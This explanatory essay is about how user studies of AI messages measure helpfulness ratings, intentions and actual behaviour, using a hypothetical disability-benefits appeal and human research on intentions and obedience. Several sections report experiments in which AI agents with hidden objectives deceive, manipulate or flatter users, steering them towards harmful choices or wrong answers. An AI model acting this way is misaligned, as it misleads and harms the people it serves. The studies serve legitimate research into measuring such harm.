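# Self-reports and actual behaviour in user studies of persuasive and challenging AI messages

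## What user studies of AI messages measure: ratings, intentions and actions

User studies of AI messages are experiments in which people read text from a language model, or talk with one, while researchers record how they respond. Participants usually respond by answering questions about how helpful the message was, what they now believe or what they would do next. Researchers and readers often draw conclusions about behaviour from these answers, but people do not reliably do what they say they will do. A study can therefore measure the answers accurately and still mislead readers about actions.

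In a hypothetical case, a benefits office refuses a woman's claim for disability support and gives her one month to appeal. She pastes the refusal letter into an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can answer questions and carry out tasks for her. In one version, the agent falsely tells her that the office almost never reverses such decisions, so an appeal is pointless. In another, it tells her that the refusal looks wrong because the office seems to have overlooked a doctor's report, and urges her to appeal before the deadline.

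The false reply is a deceptive message, meaning one that is meant to create a false belief or that hides the aim it serves. If the benefits office supplied the agent and wanted fewer appeals, the agent could use only true statements to discourage her from appealing, and the message would still be deceptive because it hid the office's aim. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines deception more narrowly, as deliberately causing false beliefs. It treats deception as a special case of manipulation, which includes any deliberate attempt to get around a person's capacity to reason. In one of the paper's experimental conditions, the model had a covert goal but was instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive. Its messages would still count as deceptive under the broader definition, because the goal was hidden.

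A challenging message disputes what the user thinks or is about to do, or urges the user to contest someone else's decision, as the reply that urges an appeal does. A message can be both challenging and deceptive, for example if an agent pushes the user to appeal because a law firm secretly pays for referrals.

### Six outcomes, from a rating to a filed appeal

Researchers could record at least six things about this woman. They form a rough ladder, with the appeal itself at the top.

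| Outcome | In the benefit case | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness rating | She scores the agent's message 6 out of 7 for usefulness | Whether the advice was true, and what she did with it |
| Belief change | Before and after the conversation, she puts her chance of winning on a scale from 0 to 100 | Whether the new belief is enough to make her act |
| Stated intention | She says she will appeal | Whether the intention lasts, and whether she can carry it out |
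| Commitment | During the study, she agrees to let the agent open an appeal form | Whether she completes the form and sends it |
| Self-reported action | A month later, she tells the researchers that she appealed | Independent confirmation |
| Observed action | The office's records show her appeal | Why she appealed, and whether it did her any good |

Perceived message effectiveness, people's own judgement of how persuasive a message is, is similar to the helpfulness rating. Researchers often use it as a proxy for actual persuasion. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, warn that it may overestimate persuasive success because participants give socially desirable answers or judge a hypothetical situation.

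Belief change is harder to confuse with politeness, since researchers can ask the same question twice. In the manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with the model for at least five turns, and then rated their view again. A comparison group read information cards instead of talking with the model. In two further tasks, participants were asked to commit in principle and to commit money, which let the researchers see whether someone whose rating had changed would also take a step with consequences outside the conversation.

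Commitment is easily confused with observed action. A person who clicks a button to say that she wants to sign a petition has made a commitment. In the petition experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues counted only people who completed the signature. Some observed actions are very small. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants selected a sponsored book 22.4 to 61.1 per cent of the time across five conditions, compared with the 20 per cent expected from a random pick among five books. This outcome is a choice rather than an opinion about a choice, which is an advantage, but picking a book is far less demanding than disputing a decision with a government office.

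Self-reported action is weaker evidence of behaviour than it seems. Participants are describing what they did rather than predicting what they will do, but they may misremember or be embarrassed to admit, for example, that they missed a deadline.

Measures closer to action are not better for every purpose. If a developer wants to know whether users find an explanation of the letter clear, asking them is sensible. Observed action can also leave out relevant information. An appeal that the user's sister wrote and posted looks the same in the office's records as one the user wrote herself. With the deceptive message, the outcome of interest is that the user doesn't appeal. But many people never appeal a refusal, whatever an AI agent tells them, so one missing appeal is no evidence that the message worked.

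### Random assignment and treatment effects

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing groups. In an invented example, a computer randomly assigns 900 people who have just had a claim refused to three groups of 300. One group gets a plain summary of the letter, another gets the deceptive message, and the third gets the challenging message. A month later, the researchers check the records and find that 75 people in the summary group appealed (25 per cent), compared with 45 in the deceptive group (15 per cent) and 120 in the challenging group (40 per cent). The treatment effect of a message is the difference in appeal rate between the group that got it and the comparison group, which here is the summary group. The effect is minus 10 percentage points for the deceptive message and plus 15 for the challenging one.

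Random assignment spreads stubborn people, people with strong claims and people who have appealed before roughly equally across the three groups, so the message is the only systematic difference between them. If the researchers had instead studied people who chose to consult an agent known for contesting decisions, a high appeal rate might only have meant that determined people seek encouragement.

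Researchers can calculate a treatment effect on ratings, intentions or actions, and these effects may differ. A deceptive message, for example, might reduce both appeals and anxiety, and so receive good ratings. However, if the comparison group sees no message, its members have nothing to rate, so researchers can calculate the message's average rating but not a treatment effect on ratings.

The meaning of an effect also depends on what the comparison group sees. Akbulut and colleagues gave their comparison group information cards that, like the model, favoured one option over the other. Their effects therefore show what a conversation with the model adds to one-sided cards, which is a tougher test than a comparison with no influence.

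### Why an intention is only a partial guide to action

Psychologists have studied the link between intention and behaviour for about fifty years, mostly in work that doesn't involve AI. One standard account is the theory of planned behaviour. According to *The utility of the integrated behavior change model*, intention is the immediate predictor of behaviour in this theory, and three things predict intention: attitude (whether the person regards the behaviour as favourable), the subjective norm (the social pressure she perceives around it) and perceived behavioural control (how easy or difficult she thinks it would be).

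In the benefit case, the deceptive message mainly affects attitude, because someone who believes that appeals never succeed will see no point in filing one. The challenging message makes the attitude to appealing more favourable, and it may also raise perceived control if it explains which report to attach. Neither message addresses the disapproval of a family that thinks making a fuss over benefits is shameful.

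The theory itself gives reason to expect a gap between intention and action, because an intention should predict behaviour only as far as it stays the same between measurement and action. The survey records her intention minutes after the conversation, but the appeal may take her most of a month. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025), a review of the field, describes a 2007 study by Conner and Godin that shows how much stability matters. The correlation between intention and behaviour (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) was .60 among people with more stable intentions and .27 among people with less stable ones.

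People can also misjudge how much control they have. A claimant may think the appeal form will take twenty minutes and then discover that she needs a letter from a consultant she last saw two years ago. Conner and Norman report that intentions predict behaviour less well as the goal gets harder, though reviews give only mixed support to the theory's more specific claim about perceived control. One explanation they cite is that people underestimate how difficult complex behaviours will be. They also report a weaker link between intention and health behaviour among people in more deprived circumstances, perhaps because the same goal is harder to reach with less time and fewer resources. If that carries over to appeals, a study that asks well-off volunteers to imagine a refused claim will probably overstate how well real claimants' intentions predict their behaviour.

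Still, Conner and Norman pooled 465 tests and found a moderate average correlation of .42 between intention and later behaviour, compared with .30 between attitude and behaviour. Intention is therefore associated with about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour (.42 squared). *The Best Laid Plans*, a paper on planning, gives a higher range of 20 to 40 per cent, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained by intention.

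### What happened when experiments changed intentions

A correlation between intention and behaviour does not show that a message that raises intention will also change behaviour. Determined people both intend to appeal and do appeal, but a message that raises someone's stated intention may not make her more determined. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* makes the general point that how well a variable predicts behaviour does not show how much behaviour will change when that variable is manipulated. To measure that change, researchers need experiments that raise intention in one group and compare its behaviour with that of a group whose intention was not raised.

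Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experimental tests in which participants were randomly assigned to groups, the treatment significantly strengthened intentions relative to the comparison group, and the researchers compared the groups' later behaviour. On average, intentions changed by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36.

The statistic d puts differences measured on different scales into a common unit:

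d = (average of the treatment group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their average. If intention scores on a 7-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, then d = 0.66 is a rise of about one point. By the usual convention, from the statistician Jacob Cohen, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Assuming bell-shaped scores, the average person in the treatment group had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of the comparison group, but was ahead of only about 64 per cent of them in behaviour.

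So behaviour moved a little more than half as far as intention. This ratio of treatment effects differs from the conversion rate, which is the share of people stating an intention who go on to act. A woman who would have appealed anyway, and does, raises the conversion rate but adds nothing to the treatment effect. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1) Vaccine in Hong Kong* cites a finding by Sheeran that about 47 per cent of people who intend to act fail to, which puts the conversion rate near 53 per cent. Its similarity to the ratio of treatment effects is a coincidence.

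Conner and Norman also report that, across the experiments in the meta-analysis, larger changes in intention went with larger changes in behaviour (a correlation of .57), which is encouraging for studies that measure only intentions. But they also describe 15 studies in which Webb and Sheeran found that intention hardly changed (d = 0.07) while behaviour still changed (d = 0.20). Measuring only intentions can therefore understate a treatment's effect on behaviour as well as overstate it.

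There is no fixed ratio between a message's effect on intention and its effect on behaviour. Conner and Norman describe two later meta-analyses alongside the 2006 one. In 11 experiments on physical activity, Rhodes and Dickau found an effect of 0.45 on intention and only 0.15 on behaviour. In 25 experiments on exercise and healthy eating, McDermott and colleagues found effects of 0.64 and 0.41. The effect on behaviour was therefore about a third of the effect on intention in the first set and nearly two thirds in the second. The 2006 average also comes only from experiments that succeeded in changing intentions, so it is of little use for predicting what an untested message will do.

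Individual studies can find no effect on behaviour. In *#LetsUnlitterUK*, an online intervention strengthened people's intentions to post anti-littering messages, but exploratory analyses suggested that it did not affect whether they posted. The researchers say one possible reason is that they designed the intervention around intentions to post.

Some researchers defend intentions as an outcome in their own right. Dablander and colleagues objected to a study of climate interventions that measured intentions and not behaviour, arguing that such studies must measure behaviour to support meaningful inferences. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Dablander et al* that changing behaviour is a key goal but not the only valid one, and that their study was about motivating action. This defence seems fair as long as the conclusion is also about motivation, but it would not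 support a claim that an AI message makes people appeal.

### What studies of persuasion by language models have recorded

The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues comparing language models with human persuaders gives a rough idea of what researchers in this newer field measure. It draws 12 effect sizes from 7 studies with 17,422 participants. Ten concern attitudes, including two that are ratings of perceived message effectiveness. One concerns intention, and one concerns behaviour, measured as how often people complied with the persuader in a quiz.

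If anything, the count overstates how much these studies measured behaviour. Where a study offered several outcomes, Hölbling and colleagues chose the one closest to actual change in belief or behaviour, and they preferred intentions and compliance to ratings whenever they could. Their sample is also narrow, because they included only direct comparisons between models and humans and ended their search in May 2025. Akbulut and colleagues nevertheless describe the earlier experiments similarly, as measuring changes in belief but not behaviour.

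More recent experiments record choices, money and signatures, so the outcomes can be compared. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of conversational AI avatars and environmental behaviour, concludes from the persuasion literature that effects on beliefs, intentions and behaviour are not interchangeable.

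## Why a deceptive message can be rated helpful and not acted on

People can rate a message as helpful without acting on it, or act on a message they rated as unhelpful. For example, the agent falsely tells the woman whose disability claim was refused that an appeal is pointless. She might rate this reply 6 out of 7 and still appeal, or rate it 2 out of 7 and act on it by letting the deadline pass. Each cell of the table below gives one possible explanation, though others would fit.

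| | She lets the deadline pass | She appeals |
|---|---|---|
| High rating (6 out of 7) | She believes the false claim and is grateful that the agent spared her a hopeless fight | She likes the clear, sympathetic reply, but her sister once won an appeal, so she files anyway |
| Low rating (2 out of 7) | She finds the reply cold and useless, but the claim about appeals sticks in her mind and she gives up | She distrusts the claim, looks up the office's figures and files |

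A participant who gives a message a low rating and then gives up may have rated it low because she believed the bad news in it. A researcher who sees only the 2 out of 7 may wrongly conclude that the participant resisted the message.

Even a full count of the four combinations of rating and action would not show the message's effect. In the invented trial, 45 of the 300 people who got the deceptive message appealed. Suppose 30 of the 200 people who rated it highly appealed, as did 15 of the 100 who rated it poorly. The appeal rate would be 15 per cent in both groups, so the rating would not help predict who will appeal.

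People who rated the message low and people who rated it high both appealed less often than the summary group, where 25 per cent appealed, but this doesn't show that the message deterred both equally. People who give low ratings may have been more or less likely to appeal from the start, and random assignment doesn't balance groups that form only after people have read the message. It would help to ask everyone how likely they are to appeal before showing them anything, and then to compare people who gave similar answers.

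### How far deceptive AI messages change answers and choices

Experiments suggest that people often take deceptive messages into account, which makes high ratings of those messages matter more. In an early experiment, reported in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people in the United States to judge 20 news headlines or trivia statements on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". After each judgement, participants saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. About half the feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only a true-or-false verdict, while others also saw a reason.

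Deceptive explanations changed participants' beliefs more than honest explanations did, and more than wrong verdicts given without a reason. The explanations came from GPT-3, a language model now several generations old, and the researchers filtered them for quality, so the experiment doesn't show how convincing a typical reply is. Participants also answered six questions about their trust in the system, but they didn't have to act on their new beliefs.

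In the first study of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 quiz takers could earn money for correct answers to ten questions with two options each. The researchers randomly assigned 180 of them to work alone, 354 to chat with a human persuader and 354 to chat with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly told to argue for either the correct answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the partner's input might not be helpful.

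People who worked alone answered 70.2 per cent of questions correctly. Accuracy was 55.1 per cent when Claude argued for the wrong answer and 62.4 per cent when a human did. Claude's deceptive messages lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, which also reduced people's earnings. In a follow-up study with DeepSeek v3, accuracy was 57.8 per cent under deceptive persuasion, compared with 75.3 per cent for people working alone.

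These quiz answers are observed choices with money at stake, but like picking a sponsored book, they take little effort, since a wrong answer is as easy to select as the right one. Quiz takers also rated their confidence in each answer, but that can't show whether people who lost money found the persuader helpful.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 233 participants that collected their views of an AI agent. Each participant was given three invented scenarios, either about purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four options out of 10, talked with the agent for at least ten turns and rated the options again. The researchers treated the highest-rated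 option as the person's choice.

Participants talked with one of three agents, all built on the language model GPT-4o. The first tried to help the user. The second had a hidden objective to steer the user towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same hidden objective plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. Afterwards, participants answered an open question about whether the agent had been helpful, and the researchers sorted the answers into "helpful" and "not helpful".

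| Agent | Purchases: decisions that shifted to a harmful option | Purchases: participants who found the agent helpful | Emotional problems: decisions that shifted to a harmful option | Emotional problems: participants who found the agent helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 12.8% | 87.2% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 86.8% | 42.3% | 86.5% |
| Hidden objective plus tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 41.5% | 75.6% |

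Both agents with a hidden objective roughly doubled harmful shifts in purchases and more than tripled them in emotional problems, yet at least three quarters of participants called them helpful. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8 per cent for the neutral agent and 62.3 per cent for the hidden-objective agent in purchases. With those figures the effect would be about 27 percentage points rather than 33.)

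Sabour and colleagues are only partly right to describe the helpfulness rates as comparable across agents. In purchases, significantly fewer people found the agent with tactics helpful than the neutral one. The groups were also small (97.5 per cent was 39 out of 40 people, and 86.8 per cent was 33 out of 38), so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

The agent with tactics also aroused more suspicion. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9 per cent of its users mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2 per cent for the agent with only a hidden objective. Yet the two agents produced almost the same share of harmful shifts. This fits the idea that people can rate a message poorly, or even suspect it, and still be swayed by it. But these percentages describe whole groups, so they don't show whether the suspicious participants were the ones who changed their minds.

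This experiment recorded how participants rated a deceptive source, but not whether they acted on its advice. Participants didn't buy anything or confront a friend, and a higher score for a harmful option is closer to a stated intention than to a purchase. Sabour and colleagues warn that reported preferences may not match real changes in thinking or behaviour. Within those limits, the results show that people liked a deceptive agent and shifted their preferences towards the options it favoured. The evidence that people rate a deceptive message as helpful and then don't act on it is indirect. This might happen for several plausible reasons, and testing each would require different data.

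### What people may be rating

When the woman rates the reply's helpfulness in a survey, she may be judging the writing. The false reply could explain the refusal letter in plain words and sympathise with her before telling her that an appeal is pointless. She could score it 6 for the explanation and still ignore the advice.

Asking separate questions about clarity, tone and accuracy helps only if participants can judge accuracy, and a successful deception prevents that. Participants in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues also scored the agents for soundness and informativeness, and the differences between agents were not statistically significant. A stronger test would vary tone and claim independently, giving randomly assigned groups a warm true reply, a warm false one, a cold true one or a cold false one. If ratings depended on warmth and the decision to appeal depended on the claim,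 the ratings would clearly reflect tone.

Participants may also give high scores out of politeness. They may want to be kind about a system that someone has obviously worked hard on, or guess that the researchers hope it will do well. Sabour and colleagues presented their study as an investigation of personalised AI assistance and paid a bonus to the top tenth of participants, partly for the quality of their dialogue. Both could have encouraged people to cooperate with the agent and speak well of it. To test for this, researchers could tell a random half of participants that the developer will read their ratings, and tell the rest that an independent team will read them without names. If the first group gave higher scores, politeness would account for some of the approval.

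Ratings from ordinary use are less exposed to this problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which the assistant could distort the user's view of reality or the user hands over moral judgements or important personal decisions to it.

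Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of these kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than rated conversations overall. These users had not been recruited for an experiment, so a wish to please researchers is unlikely to explain the result. However, the finding covers more than deception. In a separate sample of conversations, the assistant most often risked distorting reality through sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, and outright fabrication was rare.

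The same study bears on timing, because a user usually rates a message before she has felt any consequence of following it. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had happened, and here approval split:

| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs up, compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs, moral judgements or actions | Higher |
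| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had made a moral judgement against their own values | Much lower |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Much lower |

In the separate sample, some of the conversations with signs of misaligned action were with people who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the assistant and then regretted it. Some people who had adopted false beliefs had also acted, for example by ending relationships or cancelling subscriptions, but most of them still held the belief.

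The contrast is suggestive, but the method partly produces it. The researchers often identified harmful actions by the regret users expressed, and people who say they regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. The method would miss someone who followed the advice, was harmed and never came back to complain. Users also chose whether to leave a rating, and each rating covered a whole conversation. The result is more consistent with ratings dropping when people recognise that a message misled them, and it doesn't show that acting on a message lowers its rating.

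Researchers could test this by collecting the rating twice, once right after the message and again after the outcome is known. The woman whose claim was refused might still rate the reply highly the second time, because if she lets the deadline pass, she never learns whether she would have won. The researchers would have to tell her how often such appeals succeed and then ask again.

### Why the action may not follow

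The woman may have made up her mind before she opened the agent. If she had already decided to appeal, she might find the reply's summary of the letter useful and file as planned. If she had already decided not to, she might rate the reply highly for agreeing with her, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that it had persuaded her. Asking about her plans before she saw the message would reveal both cases, but the question might prompt her to think harder about appealing.

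Some people who appear to obey a deceptive message would have made the same choice without it. In the quiz experiment, participants gave the wrong answer about 45 per cent of the time when Claude argued for it. But people working alone were wrong about 30 per cent of the time, so roughly two thirds of those wrong answers needed no persuasion. Sabour and colleagues found something similar in purchases, where more than a quarter of decisions shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with the neutral agent. Without a comparison group, researchers would have attributed all such choices to the deceptive messages.

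A deceptive message can also help someone reach the decision it was meant to prevent. The woman may read that the office almost never reverses its decisions, wonder where the agent got this, and reread the refusal letter. If she then notices that the letter never mentions her doctor's report, she has a better case and may honestly call the reply helpful. Her estimate of her chances would rise from before the message to after it, although the message was meant to lower it. Her answer to an open question about her reasons would show why.

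In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, some participants moved to the good option after talking with an agent that was steering them away from it. This happened in about 5 per cent of purchase decisions and 12 per cent of emotional ones, compared with around 30 per cent of each with the neutral agent. The steering agent may have unintentionally helped some people reason their way to the good option, but scores also drift when people rate the same options twice.

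Liu and colleagues found clearer signs that people learn to resist. Across the ten questions, quiz takers became less likely to follow Claude when it argued for wrong answers, with no significant decline when it argued for right ones. Overall compliance with Claude was 72.6 per cent before a quiz taker had stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the correct answer while Claude argued against it, and 60.5 per cent afterwards. There was no similar drop when the persuader was human. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but it suggests that a single rating at the end of a long conversation could cover both messages that the person followed and messages that she had learned to discount.

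Another user may like the advice but plan to check it before acting. If the researchers stop recording after a day, she looks the same in the data as someone who ignored the message. They could tell the two apart by following her until the appeal deadline and, with her permission, logging whether she looked up the office's figures or rang an advice line.

Self-reports suggest that many people check AI answers, but only some of the time. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States who reported receiving deceptive answers from ChatGPT. About 44 per cent said they occasionally checked its answers, and about 9 per cent said they always did. After a deceptive answer, 54 per cent carried on using it, 39 per cent used it less and 7 per cent stopped. About 60 per cent still gave a positive score when asked whether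 ChatGPT was worth talking to, so people can think well of a source they know has misled them.

The survey's definition of deception includes oversimplified or outdated answers, which are not deceptive unless someone meant them to mislead. Its evidence that people check answers is also self-reported.

Checking also affects how far the quiz results apply outside the experiment. Liu and colleagues told participants they would exclude anyone who used web search or other AI tools. People who can look things up may be harder to mislead if they do.

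Finally, people may not act on a message because doing so takes time or money. Suppose the agent urges the woman to appeal through the law firm that secretly pays for referrals. She finds this helpful and decides to call because of it, but the firm wants a fee in advance and an hour of paperwork, so she never becomes a client. To test this explanation, researchers could randomly give some people a form already filled in and others a blank one. If more people signed up with the filled-in form while ratings stayed the same, effort was part of the obstacle.

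By contrast, she can act on the false reply that an appeal is pointless by doing nothing. Every obstacle that stops people from acting on good intentions, such as a long form or a missing letter from a consultant, helps this deception succeed. Researchers who test only deceptive messages that urge people to buy or sign something could therefore underestimate the effect of messages that persuade people to let a right lapse.

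## Saying one would challenge a decision and actually challenging it

The obstacles that make it hard to object to a decision help a message that discourages objecting and hinder one that urges it. The gap between what people say they would do and what they do can be especially wide when acting means standing up to a person or office with power over them.

### Predicted and actual challenge in two experiments

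*Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment* (Woodzicka and LaFrance, 2001) compared how women imagined responding to sexually harassing questions with how other women actually responded. In the first study, 197 women aged 18 to 21 read about a job interview in which a 32-year-old man asks the applicant whether she has a boyfriend, whether people find her desirable and whether she thinks it is important for women to wear bras to work. The instructions told the women to write how they thought they would react, not how they should.

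In the second study, 50 women came to what they believed was an interview for a research assistant job. Half of them, chosen at random, got the same three questions. The other half got three questions that were equally surprising but not harassing, such as whether people found them morbid. A hidden camera recorded the interviews.

| Response to the harassing questions | Women who imagined the interview (197) | Women in the interview (25) |
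|---|---|---|
| Ignored the harassment | 32% | 52% |
| Asked the interviewer to clarify the question | 6% | 20% |
| Politely asked why he wanted to know, or called the question irrelevant | 62% | 40% |
| Confronted him rudely | 12% | 0% |
| Left the interview | 16% | 0% |
| Reported him to a supervisor | 6% | 0% |
| Refused to answer at least one question | 68% | 0% |

(Some women responded in several ways, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.)

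Even the 40 per cent figure overstates how confrontational the women in the interview were. Four in five of those who asked the interviewer why he wanted to know had first answered his question, and asked only at the end, when they could ask questions of their own. A study that recorded only their immediate responses would have missed most of these challenges.

The emotions women expected also differed from those reported in the real interview. Of the women who imagined the interview, 27 per cent expected to be angry and 2 per cent expected to be afraid. In the real interview, 16 per cent reported anger and 40 per cent reported some fear. Nerves about the interview don't explain the fear, because women who got the harassing questions were significantly more afraid than women who got the merely surprising ones. More frightened women were less likely to confront the interviewer (a correlation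 of −.40), while anger was almost unrelated to confrontation (.05). These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 25 women.

The researchers did not randomly assign women to imagine the interview or to attend it, and those who imagined it were younger on average. But the gap is too large to be due to chance in the small sample. A sample of 25 would contain no refusals about one time in twenty if 11 per cent of all women would refuse to answer, but practically never if 68 per cent would.

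Participants in *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) could object much more safely than someone in a job interview, who may lose the job by protesting. A stern experimenter told 149 students in Amsterdam, one at a time, about a study in Rome that had kept six people completely isolated, unable to see or hear anything. He said that all six had panicked, and that two had asked to stop but the researchers had carried on. He wanted to repeat the study on students, and asked each participant to write a message persuading fellow students to take part, using words such as "exciting" and "superb" and leaving out the harms.

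He mentioned that a university committee was still deciding whether to approve the study, and that its forms were in the next room. He then left the participant alone in that room for seven minutes with a computer, the forms and a mailbox. To report the study, the participant only had to tick a box on a form and post it, without giving a name. The researchers also described the set-up in detail to 138 other students and asked what they would do and what the average student would do.

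| | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for the average student | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Report the study | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

Predictions about the average student were more accurate, but the predicted reporting rate was still about four times the actual rate.

The experiment suggests that at most about 15 per cent of people who expected to report the study would have followed through (9.4 divided by 64.5). This is a rough ceiling rather than a measured rate, because different people made the predictions and faced the request. The calculation assumes that the two groups were alike and that everyone who reported the study would have predicted doing so. The figure cited earlier for intentions in general was about 53 per cent.

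Part of the gap may be a matter of attention. The students who made predictions had read a description of the situation, while a nervous participant could overlook the mailbox. Bocchiaro and colleagues suspect that some participants who refused to write the message never thought to look into the forms. But overlooking a form can't explain why 123 of the 149 participants wrote the message. (That number includes nine of the 14 who reported the study. A researcher who looked only at the messages would have counted those nine as obedient.)

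Both papers compare their results with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s. In the first experiment, 65 per cent of participants obeyed orders to give another person what seemed to be lethal electric shocks, although people who only heard about the situation predicted that most would disobey.

People sometimes defy authority in large numbers. In Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010), *Defying unjust authority*, participants were ordered to make increasingly hostile comments to another participant whenever he failed a trial. Only 30 per cent followed the orders, and the majority refused at some point. Refusing may have been easier because the harm fell on someone in the same session rather than on students who might sign up later. It would therefore be a mistake to reduce every prediction of defiance by the same amount.

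Overestimates can also hide a message's effect. In Amsterdam, nearly everyone predicted that they would refuse or report without encouragement, so a message urging them to object could hardly have raised that figure, but it could have made a large difference among the students who faced the real request.

### What people leave out when they imagine a challenge

Some of the obstacles missing from a written description are social. Obedient participants in Amsterdam explained themselves with remarks such as "It was expected of me". A person reading a description of the experimenter does not feel that expectation. Even people who think of objecting at the time may keep quiet. Woodzicka and LaFrance cite a laboratory study by Swim and Hyers in which 45 per cent of the women who thought about confronting a sexist remark said nothing in public.

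People can also easily overlook fear of retaliation. Bocchiaro and colleagues cite research in which at least half of whistleblowers lost their jobs. The woman whose disability claim was refused has no job to lose by appealing, but she may worry that the office will re-examine her other benefits. But she can write her appeal at home without an official watching, so the two experiments probably exaggerate how much social pressure would hold her back.

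Paperwork is likely to matter more in her case, and the better evidence on it comes from American health insurance. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* (2026) combines a national survey with focus groups of people whose insurer had refused to pay for care. Sally said staff passed her calls back and forth and nobody returned her voicemails for two or three days. Others said that while they waited for the insurer to decide, their doctor's office or hospital had threatened to send the unpaid bill to debt collectors. Oscar, a man in his thirties, was busy and worried about his credit record, so he paid for his lab tests and didn't appeal.

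Many people also don't know that they can object. *Consumer Survey Highlights Problems with Denied Health Insurance Claims* (Pollitz, Pestaina and colleagues, 2023) reports that 69 per cent of people with a denied claim did not know whether they had a right to appeal, and 86 per cent did not know which government agency to call for help. A researcher who asks "Would you appeal?" tells the participant that an appeal is possible, which removes an obstacle that would have stopped many people in real life.

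Finally, people may doubt that objecting will work. When the Commonwealth Fund asked people why they hadn't appealed, many said an appeal would make no difference. Others doubted that they had the right to appeal or were confused about whom to contact.

Researchers can put some of this into a hypothetical question by stating the deadline, showing the real form and saying how often appeals succeed. That should make the predictions more realistic, but participants still won't be ill or in debt because of the decision, and they won't have to ring the office again next week.

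The survey by Pollitz and colleagues allows a comparison similar to the one in Amsterdam. It asked about Consumer Assistance Programs, public services in some American states that help people resolve insurance problems and file appeals. While 79 per cent of all insured adults said they would be at least somewhat likely to use such a program if they had a problem, 3 per cent of those who had had a problem in the past year said they had contacted one. Some people in the second group lived in states without a program, so the comparison overstates how many failed to follow through. Where a program exists, private insurers must include its contact details in their denial notices, but people may not read that far.

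### How often people appeal when a platform removes their posts

Social media companies use human reviewers and automated systems to remove posts and suspend accounts. West (2018), in *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, surveyed 519 users who had experienced this. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) reports that 230 of them had appealed (44 per cent) and 245 had chosen not to (47 per cent). It doesn't account for the other 44 users.

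Some of the people who didn't appeal said they didn't know how, and some expected no reply. The experience of those who did appeal suggests these doubts were reasonable. Users complained that the platform had told them they could appeal but not how, that nobody answered, or that they couldn't reach a human.

These actions are self-reported, and people who agree to answer a survey about having their posts removed are probably more aggrieved than the average user, so the share of all removals that users contest could be much lower than 44 per cent.

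Official figures don't show how often people challenge decisions when they can. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, users can challenge a platform's decision through the platform's own complaints system. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through these systems and that platforms reversed 30 per cent of them. These appeals are observed behaviour, but the Commission doesn't give the number of decisions that users could have appealed, so an appeal rate can't be calculated from these figures.

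### Why appeal rates for health insurance range from under 1 per cent to about half

Health insurance has better records, but the published appeal rates vary widely. The lowest comes from *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) by KFF, an American health policy organisation. It analysed reports from insurers that sell plans through HealthCare.gov, the federal website for people who buy their own cover. In 2024, these insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Patients appealed against at least 262,982 of them, or about 3 in every 1,000.

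| Source | Who or what is in the denominator | What counts as a challenge | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, insurers' reports for 2024 | Claims that insurers denied after treatment | A formal appeal to the insurer | Under 1% |
| Pollitz and colleagues, survey in 2023 | Insured adults who said they had had a denied claim in the past year | A formal appeal | 15% |
| Pollitz and colleagues, survey in 2023 | The same adults | Any step to resolve their biggest insurance problem, such as phoning the insurer | 84% |
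| Commonwealth Fund, survey in 2025 | Privately insured adults who said an insurer had denied them or a family member care that a doctor recommended | Saying that they had appealed | About half |

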